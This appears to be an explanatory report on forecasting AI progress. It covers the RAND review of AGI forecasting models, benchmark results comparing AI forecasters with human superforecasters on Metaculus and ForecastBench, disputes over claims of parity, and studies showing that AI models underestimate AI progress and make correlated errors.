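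Google has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen steadily, and it attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra computing power and investment. In the same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already making training and releases faster, according to *2027* by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, was calling AI a major factor in recent gains,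 The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements may not conflict. A company can release models more often without making more total progress per year, and things may have changed between October and late November. The steady index is also ambiguous, because if research problems get harder each year, AI's help might be just enough to keep progress at the old rate, and the index would look the same as if AI had contributed nothing.

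### Faults the models share

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues finds that AGI forecasters lack nearly everything they would need to learn which model to trust. They have no resolved forecasts, and few outsiders have tested the influential models they rely on. The benchmarks behind the trends stop being useful, often within two years of release, and some test questions have leaked into training data, which raises scores without raising ability. Sarma and colleagues are more confident about some of the inputs, such as computing power, because hardware economics and large investments make them fairly regular.

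Sarma and colleagues also note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this agreement strengthens the evidence for them. It probably does, but less than it would if the methods were independent, because forecasters using different methods look at the same published trends. The AI Futures Project's model used METR's measurements, and the correction to Biological Anchors used Epoch AI's estimates. A mistake in either source would affect forecasts across much of the field.

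The review recommends treating forecasting models as climate scientists treat theirs, with outsiders challenging the assumptions and regularly comparing predictions with results. It also says that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence is difficult when a few companies hold the most important evidence and METR can see it only with their permission.

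The November forecasts have one advantage over Biological Anchors in that they can be checked soon. Unless companies or governments void the forecast by deliberately slowing development, people should know by January 2028 whether any leading company has an AI that can replace its best researchers.

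## Tests of AI systems as forecasters

Language models read far faster than people and their training covers every subfield, so they should be unusually good at forecasting AI if the main obstacles are the volume of research and specialisation. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on general news, but the results of the few tests on AI research are much less encouraging.

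### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are language models inside a program that takes them through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi. The system splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and retrieves news and data, discarding whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

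Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that splitting a question into parts slightly improved the average Brier score, from 0.141 to 0.132. The choice of model made a larger difference, with scores ranging from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The greatest advantage of these systems is how much they can read. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take the writer a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Hindustan Times explains that developers can also have a system forecast a past event from old data, then change its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way because they can't forget how an event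 turned out. If the model's training text ends before the event, such practice provides the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for expertise.

Giving an AI system more to read doesn't always improve its forecasts. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven different search arrangements, including no search. The model scored higher with Metaculus's usual news service than without search, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

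### Contests against people

In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before. In the spring cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang, an independent developer in Texas, built the September winner in under 150 hours. It beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times cautions that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

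Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which ten professionals with excellent records answer the same questions as the bots. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for every season with a professional team.

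| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it, for example 41% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means that the bots' probability was 99.7% of the professionals'. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance about 93% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because the sample is small. In spring, with 99 questions, the uncertainty range ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

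The best individual professionals still beat the best individual bots. In summer, four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The professionals had some advantages in spring, when they could discuss each question with one another and had three days to answer it, while the bots had an hour and a half.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, far worse than the ten best. Metaculus also found in spring that results got worse as teams grew beyond about ten bots, apparently because the additional bots were less skilled. Combining everyone's forecasts had worked much better in the 2022 tournament.

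### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

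AI reached parity with superforecasters sooner than they had expected. In a survey published that February, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Superforecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress even in their own specialty, although matching them is not quite the same as beating them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, but its objections are specific enough to check. The superforecasters made forecasts only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. The AI systems have improved since then and answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time,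 and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and it also found near-parity.

Good Judgment's second objection is that many questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, favour systems that can look up a lot of data. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

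Another objection is that AI systems may copy human forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

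The institute's own simple models did much better on market questions when they were given the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Nearly all of these models' success on market questions therefore came from forecasts the crowd had already made. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so copying doesn't clearly make the comparison unfair. But the models' reliance on prices matters for questions about AI research, which often have no market.

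The best systems probably do more than copy market prices. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, bets on questions where its system's forecast differs from the market price. Its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June, which would be hard to achieve by copying, though a gain that small over a few months may be luck.

### Questions the contests leave out

The questions in these contests are mostly about general news over a few months. AI is one of 17 subjects in FutureEval, and Metaculus's examples are more about companies than research, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March 2026. A system could answer that question well without understanding any subfield of AI.

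AI timelines require forecasts over years or decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over longer periods. Nobody has tested this properly, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely AGI is by 2035 if they restrict chip sales. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, researchers at the institute thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

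Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of a policy. Governments might restrict chips because AI is advancing quickly, in which case AGI could be more likely in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions delay it. To isolate the policy's effect, researchers would need to rerun history with only the policy changed. They can do this in a computer game, which is one purpose of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test based on the strategy game Freeciv. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the same test and finds that more capable models can make worse forecasts when a shock such as a war breaks a trend. A game resembles AI research only loosely, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better model will always be a better forecaster.

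### Forecasting AI progress itself

AI forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters did. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. One miss proves little, but superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's comparison, so matching superforecasters is weak evidence that an AI system can predict AI progress well.

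A general forecasting habit may be partly to blame. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust only slightly for the case at hand. Metaculus tells its own bots to do something similar, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice, though good for elections, is bad for a quantity that doubles every four months. The institute's researchers say that telling a system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't solve the problem, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

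Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest relevant test, reported in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI, into questions for six models. On questions from many subfields, GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

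All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, partly because of the test's design. Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for advances that had already happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for delays would look too pessimistic. A separate question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026 the record on OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the models predicted when it would reach 83%. It reached that score in May, earlier than any of them had predicted.

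Wu and colleagues also tested directly whether reading more improves forecasts. Letting GPT-5.4 search material from before its training ended raised its score for predicting dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search, which could find the answer itself, added another 0.44. Reading more of the earlier literature therefore closed about a seventh of the gap between the scores with no search and with unrestricted search. The rest reflects chance, information that did not yet exist and the model's failure to draw the right conclusions from what it had read.

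Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The people's score shows that the evidence contained useful clues, although some participants may have half-remembered the results. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and none of the six models tested was among the best available at the end of that year. The test also used models on their own, not the elaborate systems that win contests.

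### Old training text

A model's training text ends months before anyone uses it, and this gap matters more in a field that changes quickly. Suppose the text ends in August 2025 and someone asks the model about time horizons in December 2026. If horizons double every four months, they will have doubled four times, so a model that relied on memory would start from a figure one-sixteenth of the current one.

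Searching for the latest result should correct the starting point, but it may not correct the model's idea of how fast things change. The OSWorld question stated the current record, and the models still predicted too late a date. Nor did models with newer training text always do better in Wu and colleagues' test:

| Model | Training text ends | Median error in dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months late |
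| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months late |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months late |

These figures cover all the sciences, and each model was tested only on advances made after its training data ended, so the comparison is imperfect. But the age of the training data alone can't explain why GPT-4o's typical error was so much larger than Llama 3.3's.

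### Many models, similar mistakes

Combining forecasts from several models may help less than combining forecasts from several people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

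According to the earlier formula for averaging experts, averaging three equally accurate forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by about 8%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 12%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three reduces it by 32%.

As models improve, their forecasts may become more likely to be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study did not test forecasting, but shared training text and news sources could easily lead models to make similar errors there too. If every model underestimates AI progress, their agreement on a late date for a milestone is little evidence that the date is right.

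Developers can reduce the problem by choosing models that disagree. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the most accurate combinations of models on Metaculus questions. The best combinations used accurate models that made different errors, and Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like the others'. The researchers could check which disagreements helped because the questions had known answers. Nobody can yet do that for AGI timelines, and a model that disagrees with the rest may be wrong.
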